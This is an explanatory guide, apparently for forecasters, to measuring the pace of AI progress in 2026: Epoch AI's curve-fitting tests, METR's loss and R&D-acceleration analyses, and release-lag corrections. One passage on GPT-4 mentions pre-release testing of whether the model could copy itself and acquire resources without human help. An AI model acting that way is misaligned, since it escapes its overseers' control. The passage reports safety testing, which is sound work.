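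The November record was therefore probably ahead of the trend, but it is weak evidence of a break. Hong reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of the index with Fable 5.2. This strengthens the evidence because a fluke in one model's scores would not raise both, although an error in the index itself could.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

One result cannot establish a new rate of progress, so Epoch AI tested whole series in April 2026. It used four measures:

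- **The ECI**, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5.
- **METR's time horizon** at 50% success, on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.
- **A mathematics index**, which combines several sets of problems, from school competitions to research-level questions, using the method behind the ECI.
- **An index based on WeirdML**, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

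The researchers then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the equations below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Equation | What it means for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | Reasoning models may have their own level and rate |
| Bent line | Straight, with at most one bend | The rate may change once |
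| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Scores head for infinity at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past results better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted results that it had not been fitted to. The procedure is called expanding-window cross-validation, and for the ECI it ran as follows:

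1. Fit all eight curves to the results up to June 2024.
2. Use each curve to predict the later results, and record the errors.
3. Add the next result to the fitting data and repeat, until the data run out.
4. Compare the average errors. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead, a horizon that the researchers had chosen in advance.

The errors were root mean square errors, which give large errors extra weight. Starting dates for the other measures ranged from January 2024 to January 2025, depending on how much early data each had.

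Epoch AI also prepared every series in four ways, because the choice of data points can affect the answer. One version contained only record-setting models. Another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two converted the records to daily values so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. One of these held the frontier flat until the next record, and the other drew a straight line between records. The researchers also removed single results or short stretches of data to see whether that changed which curve did best.

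The main findings held in all four versions. The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all sped up, and the reasoning split, with its step and steeper slope, predicted them best. A single straight line predicted WeirdML best.

Epoch AI's September 2026 update estimated the size of the break in the ECI. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6, a step of 4.7 points. The lines then rose by 14 and 6 points a year, so the gap widened by about 8 points a year. After seven months, the faster growth had added as much to the gap as the initial step.

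This is good evidence of an acceleration but weaker evidence about its form. On individual measures, several of the other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split. A quadratic or exponential curve keeps speeding up, while the reasoning split settles at a new constant rate. The September data favour a constant rate, because the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 lie close to a straight line, typically within about a point. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 are above that line, and if the next few records are too, a curve that keeps bending upwards will become more plausible.

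The cause is also less certain than the name "reasoning split" suggests. Within the same few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, using more computing power on each answer, and having models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI's test cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### Beyond mathematics and programming

The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can automatically reward correct answers millions of times during reinforcement learning. Good judgment about which project to fund is much harder to reward automatically, so this method could triple the pace of progress in mathematics while improving such judgment much less.

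Progress on WeirdML, a programming test, did not speed up. This is at most weak evidence against the pattern, because there is little early data and companies have not concentrated their recent training on working under the test's tight limits.

Progress can be uneven even between mathematics and programming. Lee calculated separate ECI scores for the two, and GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A forecaster tracking only programming would have seen no new record, although the overall index had one. The safest reading of Epoch AI's study is that progress on checkable technical problems accelerated in 2024. A forecaster needs a separate series for other work before assuming that progress accelerated there too.

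### How a test can find the wrong break

Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, shows how much the method can affect the result. It used ECI data up to December 2025 and looked for a single date when the frontier's rate of progress changed. For each of 5,000 possible dates, it fitted two connected straight lines to the data, then chose the date with the smallest errors. That date was 8 April 2024, when progress appeared to speed up from 8 points a year to 15.

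The bent line scored better than a single straight line on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The evidence was moderate, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, so a forecaster who had thought the two descriptions equally likely should now favour the bend by nearly 6 to 1. Those odds come from only 17 records, and the speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. When the researchers resampled the records, the straight line had the better BIC about a fifth of the time.

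The estimated date of the break is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models until September 2024. Taken at face value, this rules them out as the cause, but the analysis required the two lines to meet at the break, so it could not include a step. If progress made a step in September 2024 and then continued at a faster rate, two connected lines could fit this only by bending earlier, so that the steeper line had time to reach the higher level. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the two lines cross in early February 2024 if the steeper one is extended backwards. An estimate of April 2024 is therefore about what one would expect from a real step in September 2024. On METR's time horizons, the estimated break was in October 2024.

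Searching for the date also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a forecaster who tests one date, chosen in advance, has a 5% risk of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the same level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so they are not independent and the real risk is lower, but it is still well above 5%. AIC and BIC do not fully correct for this because they count the date as one ordinary parameter, however many dates the forecaster tries.

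The reasoning split is less exposed to this problem because it sorts models by how their developers built them, so nobody can move the break date until the fit improves. But Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had scored well when it chose the eight curves, and cross-validation cannot correct for that. The cleanest test is to name a possible cause and date from the release history, write down the prediction, and wait for new results.

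A bend can also appear because an analysis compared too few shapes. The earlier analysis did not test a smooth exponential. If progress had been speeding up gradually all along, two straight lines would still have fit the data better than one, and the break date would mean very little. The April 2026 study reduced this risk by including five curves that speed up smoothly.

**Records-only data** add a subtler bias, because models set records partly through luck, so record scores are on average a little too high. The next model then has to beat a lucky score, which can make steady progress look like a leap followed by a stall. Many record gains are also smaller than the measurement error. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but the 90% interval around GPT-5 Pro's score was nearly four points wide.

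A chart of records also leaves out near misses. The ECI data of 1 September 2026 contain no new record after the one Claude Fable 5 set in June. But in July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and both came within about a point and a half of that record. Someone who saw only the records would conclude that little had happened since June. Plotting each company's main releases next to the records is an easy way to avoid this.

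### Telling a step from a new rate

A forecaster can distinguish a level shift from a slope change only after later releases. How long that takes depends on the size of the change, the scatter of the results and the time between results.

Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line through N records, starting with the surprising one. If they are evenly spaced, the standard error of the estimated rate, which is its typical error, is:

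standard error = s ÷ (τ × √(N(N² − 1)/12))

Here s is the typical distance of a record from the line, and τ (tau) is the time between records in years. For the ECI since September 2024, s is about 1.2 points and τ is about 0.145 years, or 53 days. With four records, the standard error is 1.2 ÷ (0.145 × 2.24) = 3.7 points a year. If the rate had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the difference of 14 would be almost four times the standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. With three records, the difference would be only 2.4 times the standard error.

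The next table gives the number of later records needed for the difference to reach three standard errors.

| New rate (old rate: 14 points a year) | Later records needed | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (doubled) | 3 | 5 months |
| 21 (up by half) | 5 | 9 months |
| 17.5 (up by a quarter) | 8 | 14 months |

These are probably minimum waits. The surprising result is likely to be a little too high, for the reason given above, and including it makes the line that follows look flatter, so it is safer to leave it out and wait for one more record. But a faster rate might bring more frequent records, which would shorten the wait.

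The break of 2024 is a useful check on the calculation. When o1-mini came out, its score of 136.6 was inside the 90% range for models without reasoning training, which reached almost 138. It was well above the line but could have been luck. Three months later o1 scored 142.7, more than three points above the top of the range, so something had clearly changed. A single large step could still have explained most of it. By the time OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, a line through the four reasoning records rose by about 16 points a year, with a standard error of 2.5. That was almost four standard errors above the old rate of 6. The wait had been seven months and three later records. (This uses today's scores. A forecaster at the time would have had fewer benchmarks to go on and might have needed longer.)

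AI Impacts used a quicker rule of thumb. It assumed a faster rate only after two jumps in a row, and then started a new trend from the third point. A forecaster applying this rule to the ECI would have recognised the faster rate after o1, four months earlier than with the calculation above. That would have been correct, but two high scores in a row can also come from luck or a change in the index. The rule suits a forecaster who would lose more by reacting late than by reacting to a false alarm.

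By this calculation, even a doubling of the rate after Claude Fable 5.2 would be hard to confirm before about April 2027 if records keep arriving at the usual pace. Until then, the forecaster should keep two forecasts. The frontier should reach about 188 by November 2027 if Fable 5.2 was a one-off step, or about 202 if it marked a doubling of the rate. A forecaster who thinks a one-off step is three times as likely as a doubling could average the two and get 191.5, but neither explanation leads to that score. The forecaster would do better to report both numbers with their odds and revise the odds with each new record.

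## What to do when capability measures disagree

In November and early December 2026, forecasters received three findings about the pace of AI progress that are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling about seven times as fast as before. The ECI, which scores finished models, showed no clear break in trend over the same months. Anthropic's version of that index, the AECI, was rising nearly twice as fast as it had until late 2025. It is more useful to find out why the three differ than to average them into one rate, which would be a mistake because they cover different companies and stages of training.

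### What OpenAI's loss curve measures

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pretraining teaches them to predict the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a long text and averages the negative logarithms:

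loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probabilities are therefore about 37%, 40% and 47%.

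In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence and that later methods mostly harness it. He therefore published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to these data for METR, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR's estimates of this ratio range from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

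A speed-up is the opposite of what scaling laws would suggest. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the computing power its developer spends on training. A common form is:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. C is computing power, and A and α are constants. Suppose a model's loss is 0.5 above the floor, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fifth of the remaining gap. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.32 and 0.256, so the loss falls by 0.1, then 0.08, then 0.064. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year.

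Better methods can substitute for extra chips, so forecasters often use "effective" computing power, which counts both. But a sevenfold speed-up is hard to explain by growth in effective computing power. If that had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow at least 4⁷-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year for the loss to fall seven times as fast. No company could keep that up for long. Either the earlier rate was unusually low for OpenAI, or the new one is temporary, or the test exaggerates the change.

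### Delayed work or a new rate

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in the LessWrong forum thread *gw's Shortform*, thinks the earlier rate was unusually low. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026 it finished a model nicknamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then train a few larger models in quick succession with computing power it already had. The timing is plausible, since gw counts five to six months between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", though without claiming it is definitely what happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

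OpenAI's figures give this account some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. But it had fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released at most about a year apart. METR's line for 2022–2025 therefore averages a rapid fall with a long period of little change. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is about double the rate of METR's earlier line and far less than seven times.

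Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, is the closest thing to a control group for OpenAI's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that only the slopes are comparable, because each company tests on its own code. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. Delayed work therefore probably explains a good part of the break in OpenAI's curve, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because a stall at OpenAI would not make Anthropic's loss fall faster.

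The order of OpenAI's models is another difficulty for gw's account. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 with about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the fall in loss came after it, and the unreleased model that METR left out has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. A backlog should eventually run out, but by November there was no sign of that.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-back code is small. A change in tokens may also distort the curve, because GPT-4o divides text using a larger vocabulary than GPT-4. If it needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information, and a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 0.947 even though the model predicts the code as a whole equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its chart understates the progress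 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the early line is too flat. That would exaggerate the ratio of seven, but it could not produce the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the vocabulary again.

A change in training data could also make capability measures disagree. Raschka mentions that developers have to decide how much code to include in pretraining. A larger share of code would lower the model's loss on code without improving its other abilities as much.

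### Why loss and capability can part

Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge. Later training lets the model use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it to a task. Loss measures only what pretraining contributes. Anthropic's comparison of four OpenAI models, which oaoage reports, shows how much the later stages can add.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Trained to reason at length |
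|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

Someone who followed only the loss would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the AECI score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

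In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, and loss fell steeply without a matching jump in scores. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. On METR's steeper line, OpenAI's loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which at the same ratio would mean a gain of about 42 points. But OpenAI's best ECI score rose by only about 19 points between December 2025 and November 2026, from 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro to about 174 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The ratio is very rough because it comes from one pair of models, and the AECI and the ECI are not identical, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

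According to Techkoll's summary of a METR note from 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that capability measures can disagree because models differ in how well they use extra output. A model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens, and some models gain much more from this than others. The ECI and METR's capability index let models write at length, so better use of output raises a model's scores even when its prediction loss barely changes. METR thinks the balance between better prediction and better use of output has varied across OpenAI's models.

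An index could hide a break in one source of progress. Suppose it rises by 14 points a year, with 2 points from better prediction and 12 from better use of output. If those contributions change to 9 and 5, the yearly gain from better prediction has more than quadrupled, but the index still rises by 14 points.

This explanation requires the two changes to cancel out, which would be a strange coincidence if they were independent. It would be less strange if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, since one would then slow down as the other sped up. A test with a tight limit on output could check the explanation. If it is right, scores on short answers should have risen faster in 2026 even if the full index did not. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less than its reports.

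The ECI's apparent steadiness is also weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5.3 Codex held the record in February 2026 with 156.2, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, a rate of over 23 points a year. That rate overstates progress because it starts from a record below the trend and ends with one above it, and revisions to the index may have added about three points. Without those three points the rate is still close to 20, compared with the usual 14. The ECI therefore rules out a sevenfold acceleration in general capability, but a 40% acceleration could easily go unnoticed.

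### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence on Anthropic comes largely from inside the company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

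METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only chance variation under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

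METR gives two reasons why the figure for Anthropic alone might be higher than the figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the all-developer figure could be misleading. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

The cause is even less certain than the rate. METR guesses that AI's own help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing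 power used to train models was not the cause.

But companies also use computing power for experiments that never become models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand this research computing power as AI made its researchers more productive. He uses a model in which software progress depends on both inputs:

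progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute held constant, labour (work by people and AI systems) would have to become 3.2 times as large to make progress 1.9 times as fast. If labour and research compute grew together, 1.9 times as much of each would be enough. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for research compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This matters for a forecast because a company has to buy or rent research compute, and it can't keep increasing its supply as easily as it can run more copies of a model.

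Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. An outsider would need both to identify the cause. The published AECI estimate is therefore only part of METR's case. METR also notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

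A forecaster should give the conclusion real weight as the judgment of well-placed experts, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic's removal of material does not show whether that material supported the conclusion. METR quotes one Anthropic researcher who preferred an explanation other than AI assistance, but Anthropic removed the explanation.

### One speed-up per company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024 and is still active, nostalgebraist (2024) separates the ECI scores by company. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's scores show nothing similar that year. Anthropic's scores accelerated in late 2025, and this is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any internal models. Because the rate roughly doubled once at each company, nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning produced both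 accelerations and reached Anthropic later.

The industry's frontier can hide this. In an invented example, lab A's yearly gain doubles from 7 to 14 after year 1, and lab B's doubles from 9 to 18 after year 3.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 100 | 107 | 121 | 135 | 149 | 163 | 177 | 191 |
| Lab B | 97 | 106 | 115 | 124 | 142 | 160 | 178 | 196 |
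| Frontier | 100 | 107 | 121 | 135 | 149 | 163 | 178 | 196 |

Lab B's speed-up has almost no effect on the frontier until lab B takes the lead in year 6. The frontier's yearly gain then rises from 14 to 18, although each lab has doubled its own rate. Someone who looked only at lab B after year 3 would correctly report a doubling, while someone who looked only at the frontier would correctly report very little change.

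This objection makes the late-2025 break seem less puzzling, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered at first. But it is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason at length by February 2025, and that model's AECI score was seven points above its predecessor's. Anthropic would have to have scaled up this training greatly at a later date, and outsiders cannot see how much it used at each date.

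The rates are awkward for it too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15, which is close to the 14 points a year that the ECI frontier has gained since reasoning models appeared. If the two scales are similar, Anthropic was already moving at the pace that reasoning training had given the industry, and something else then doubled it. (The scales do agree closely for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though they may not higher up.)

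dprkay also redrew METR's chart in several ways to see whether a step could account for the acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier ones, so a one-off gain would be natural. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step with no change in the rate afterwards. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out, because they continue the steeper climb.

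A combination of a step and a steeper slope fits well. With a step at Mythos, dprkay finds that the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raises the ratio to 1.69. Including a step therefore explains some of the acceleration, but much of it remains.

Some points in the chart are also less independent than they look. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that each pair comes from the same pretraining run. If so, the second point in each pair adds little evidence about the trend. The smaller Opus models had recently been improving by almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. If that continued, Opus would overtake Mythos, so the faster rate probably reflects the smaller models learning from the larger ones. dprkay guesses that the rate was about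 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate, but the error bars are wide enough that chance could explain much of the pattern.

### Working through a disagreement

A forecaster facing two series that disagree can use the following procedure:

1. **Put a number on the disagreement.** Work out what size of change each series could have missed. A break in one series and no visible break in another may be compatible.
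2. **Test each series alone.** Refit it without its first model and without its latest one, and ask whether the test text, the tokens or the scoring changed at the break.
3. **Split by company.** Plot each developer's own best scores. A break at one company needs a cause at that company, and simultaneous breaks at several suggest a shared one.
4. **Split by training stage.** Compare models with similar loss to see what later training added. Where possible, compare scores with short and long outputs too.
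5. **Write down what each explanation predicts** before the next results arrive, and include combinations, since several explanations can be partly true.

For the dispute of late 2026, the predictions might look like this.

| Explanation | Loss in later models | Capability scores in later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI caught up on delayed work | OpenAI's fall slows down; Anthropic's continues as before | OpenAI makes a one-off gain, then returns to its old rate |
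| AI assistance is speeding up research | Fast falls at every company that relies heavily on AI | Rates keep rising, even where reasoning training is old |
| Reasoning training reached Anthropic late | Little effect | Anthropic stays near its new rate and does not double again |
| OpenAI's gains moved from output use to pretraining | OpenAI's fast fall continues while the shift lasts | Short-answer scores speed up more than the full index |
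| A larger model class gave Anthropic a step | One sharp drop | A higher level, then the old rate |
| The loss test is faulty | The break shrinks on other text | No effect |

Anthropic's unreleased November model, which has a high capability score, is an early test of some of these explanations. Its loss also fell sharply, according to 机器之心. This is evidence against the idea that loss has stopped mattering for capability, and slight evidence against a one-off step at Mythos. We can't tell from this whether the cause was AI assistance or a further increase in model size, since either could lower the loss and raise the score.

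Forecasters could answer one of these questions sooner with loss than with test scores. Suppose OpenAI publishes the loss of a new model six months after its last one. If the fast fall continues, the loss should be 0.078 lower. If OpenAI has used up its backlog and goes back to an average fall of 0.04 a year, it should be 0.02 lower. If single models typically land within 0.02 of the trend, with normally distributed errors, a fall of 0.03 would be about 16 times as likely under the backlog explanation. A forecaster who had considered the two explanations equally likely should then favour the backlog by about 16 to 1. Confirming even a doubling of the ECI's rate takes at least three further records.

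Until then, a forecast of ECI scores should rest mainly on the ECI. METR's estimate for all developers is its most relevant figure here, because whichever company leads sets the ECI frontier. If the factor of 1.4 carries over to the ECI, the frontier score would rise by about 20 points a year and reach about 194 by November 2027. That is a reasonable middle case between 188, if there is no lasting change, and 202, if the rate doubles. OpenAI's loss curve justifies giving the two higher cases somewhat more weight than the ECI alone would, because later training may not yet have drawn out everything the new pretrained models can do.

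## Correcting for release dates

Most of the trends above plot each model at its release date, although its developer may have had it for months by then. If that delay changes, or if companies start releasing models more often, the public trend can bend even though progress inside the companies continues at the same pace. A forecaster can correct for some of this by keeping a release history.

### Building a release history

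A release history needs five dates for each model:

1. The end of training.
2. The first use inside the company.
3. The first access for selected outsiders, such as testers or business partners.
4. The announcement.
5. The general release, when anyone who pays the price and accepts the terms can use the model.

The release lag is the time from first internal use to general release. The date of first internal use is usually missing, so the end of training often has to be used instead.

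Every date needs its own source. Developers' technical reports are often the only source for the early dates. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, for example, gives August 2022 as the end of GPT-4's training. Willison (2023) quoted OpenAI's launch text on the release day, 14 March 2023. A model can also be announced months before its release. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, according to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, but did not release it until 16 April 2025.

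Measuring from one model's announcement to another's general release distorts the pace of releases. Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced the first Gemini 4 model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026 and opened it to everyone in a second post on 13 October. The next model, Carbon, went to selected users on 28 October, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), a post by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its general release followed on 10 November. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, gives 30 September for Argon and 10 November for Carbon, a gap of 41 days. The gap is 28 days if both models are dated by announcement or both by general release.

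| Model | Training end | First internal use | Selected outsiders | Announcement | General release | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Aug 2022 | Unknown | From Aug 2022 | 14 Mar 2023 | 14 Mar 2023 | OpenAI, Willison |
| o3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 20 Dec 2024 | 16 Apr 2025 | Obsolete, Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 7 Aug 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | Unknown | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Sep 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 | Kavukcuoglu, Artificial Analysis |
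| Gemini 4 Carbon | Unknown | Unknown | 28 Oct 2026 | 28 Oct 2026 | 10 Nov 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Constantin |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 18 Nov 2026 | 18 Nov 2026 | Constantin |

Writing "unknown" is better than guessing, but a forecaster can sometimes narrow an unknown date to a range. According to Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, Gemini 4 was still in pretraining when Google's parent company reported its second-quarter results in July 2026. If Argon came from that run, its pretraining ended less than three months before selected users got access.

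The history should also include withdrawals. In mid-June 2026, a week after its release, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 60 but was unavailable (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The highest-scoring available model was Claude Opus 4.8, at 56.

### What timing does to a trend

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 14 points a year. If the company releases a model every 24 months, each one is 28 points better than the last. If it releases one every month, each step is about 1.2 points. Progress is the same on both schedules, but the 28-point step will look like a breakthrough while the monthly releases will look like minor updates.

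A constant release lag delays the public trend but does not change its slope. With a lag of seven months, the public frontier rises by 14 points a year, as the internal one does, but stays about 8 points below it.

A change in the lag bends the trend. In the next table, the company cuts its lag in month 12 from seven months to two.

| Month | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal frontier | 111.7 | 112.8 | 114.0 | 115.2 | 116.3 |
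| Public frontier, lag stays at 7 months | 103.5 | 104.7 | 105.8 | 107.0 | 108.2 |
| Public frontier, lag falls to 2 months | 103.5 | 104.7 | 111.7 | 112.8 | 114.0 |

The public frontier rises by 7 points in a single month. About 1.2 of those points are normal progress, and the other 5.8 are five months of older progress that the public had not yet seen. The scores show a perfect level shift, and no statistical test on them could distinguish it from a real jump in capability.

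If the company shortens its lag gradually, the result looks like a slope change instead. If it cuts the lag by five months over a year, the public sees 17 months of progress in 12, or about 20 points. That is the same rate as in the middle ECI forecast at the end of the last section, so anyone who sees the index rise that fast should check whether lags have been shrinking. If the lag grows by five months over a year, the public sees only about 8 points of progress.

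A shrinking lag can explain only a limited gain, because a lag cannot fall below zero. A company that starts with a seven-month lag can add at most 8 points to the public trend by shortening it. If the public frontier rises more than 8 points above the old trend, something else must be contributing.

### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI already had GPT-4, at least in an early form, when it launched ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had finished training about three months before that launch and was released seven months after training ended. To the public, GPT-4 seemed to be the result of less than four months of work after ChatGPT.

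OpenAI used the time for testing and further training. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI says the safety work took six months, while the reference page *GPT 4* quotes a figure of eight months from OpenAI's paper. The two figures may be measured from different starting points, which is a good reason to record dates and calculate durations from them.

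Epoch AI estimates progress of 8 points a year before April 2024, so a seven-month delay accounts for nearly 5 points. This probably overstates what OpenAI was holding back in August 2022, because the model kept improving until its release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center never had the final version, which OpenAI describes as better at solving problems and able to handle longer texts.

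The lag was also partly a matter of policy. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety work partly because it was concerned that the launch might set off a race among developers. It also recruited forecasters with good track records, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration from such a race. A company with close rivals has less freedom to wait, so a lag measured in 2023 may no longer hold.

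### How far GPT-5 was from GPT-4

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, many commentators took it as a sign that AI progress was slowing. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because OpenAI pretrained larger models on more text, and that this approach brought diminishing returns after GPT-4. Companies then relied on training done after pretraining, which Newport thought produced narrower gains. The AI commentator Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming" and said that few companies found the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024.

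*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that at launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning. The router, which picks a suitable version of GPT-5 for each request, then failed, and OpenAI gave paying users their older models back. These problems made a poor first impression but are not evidence about the rate of progress.

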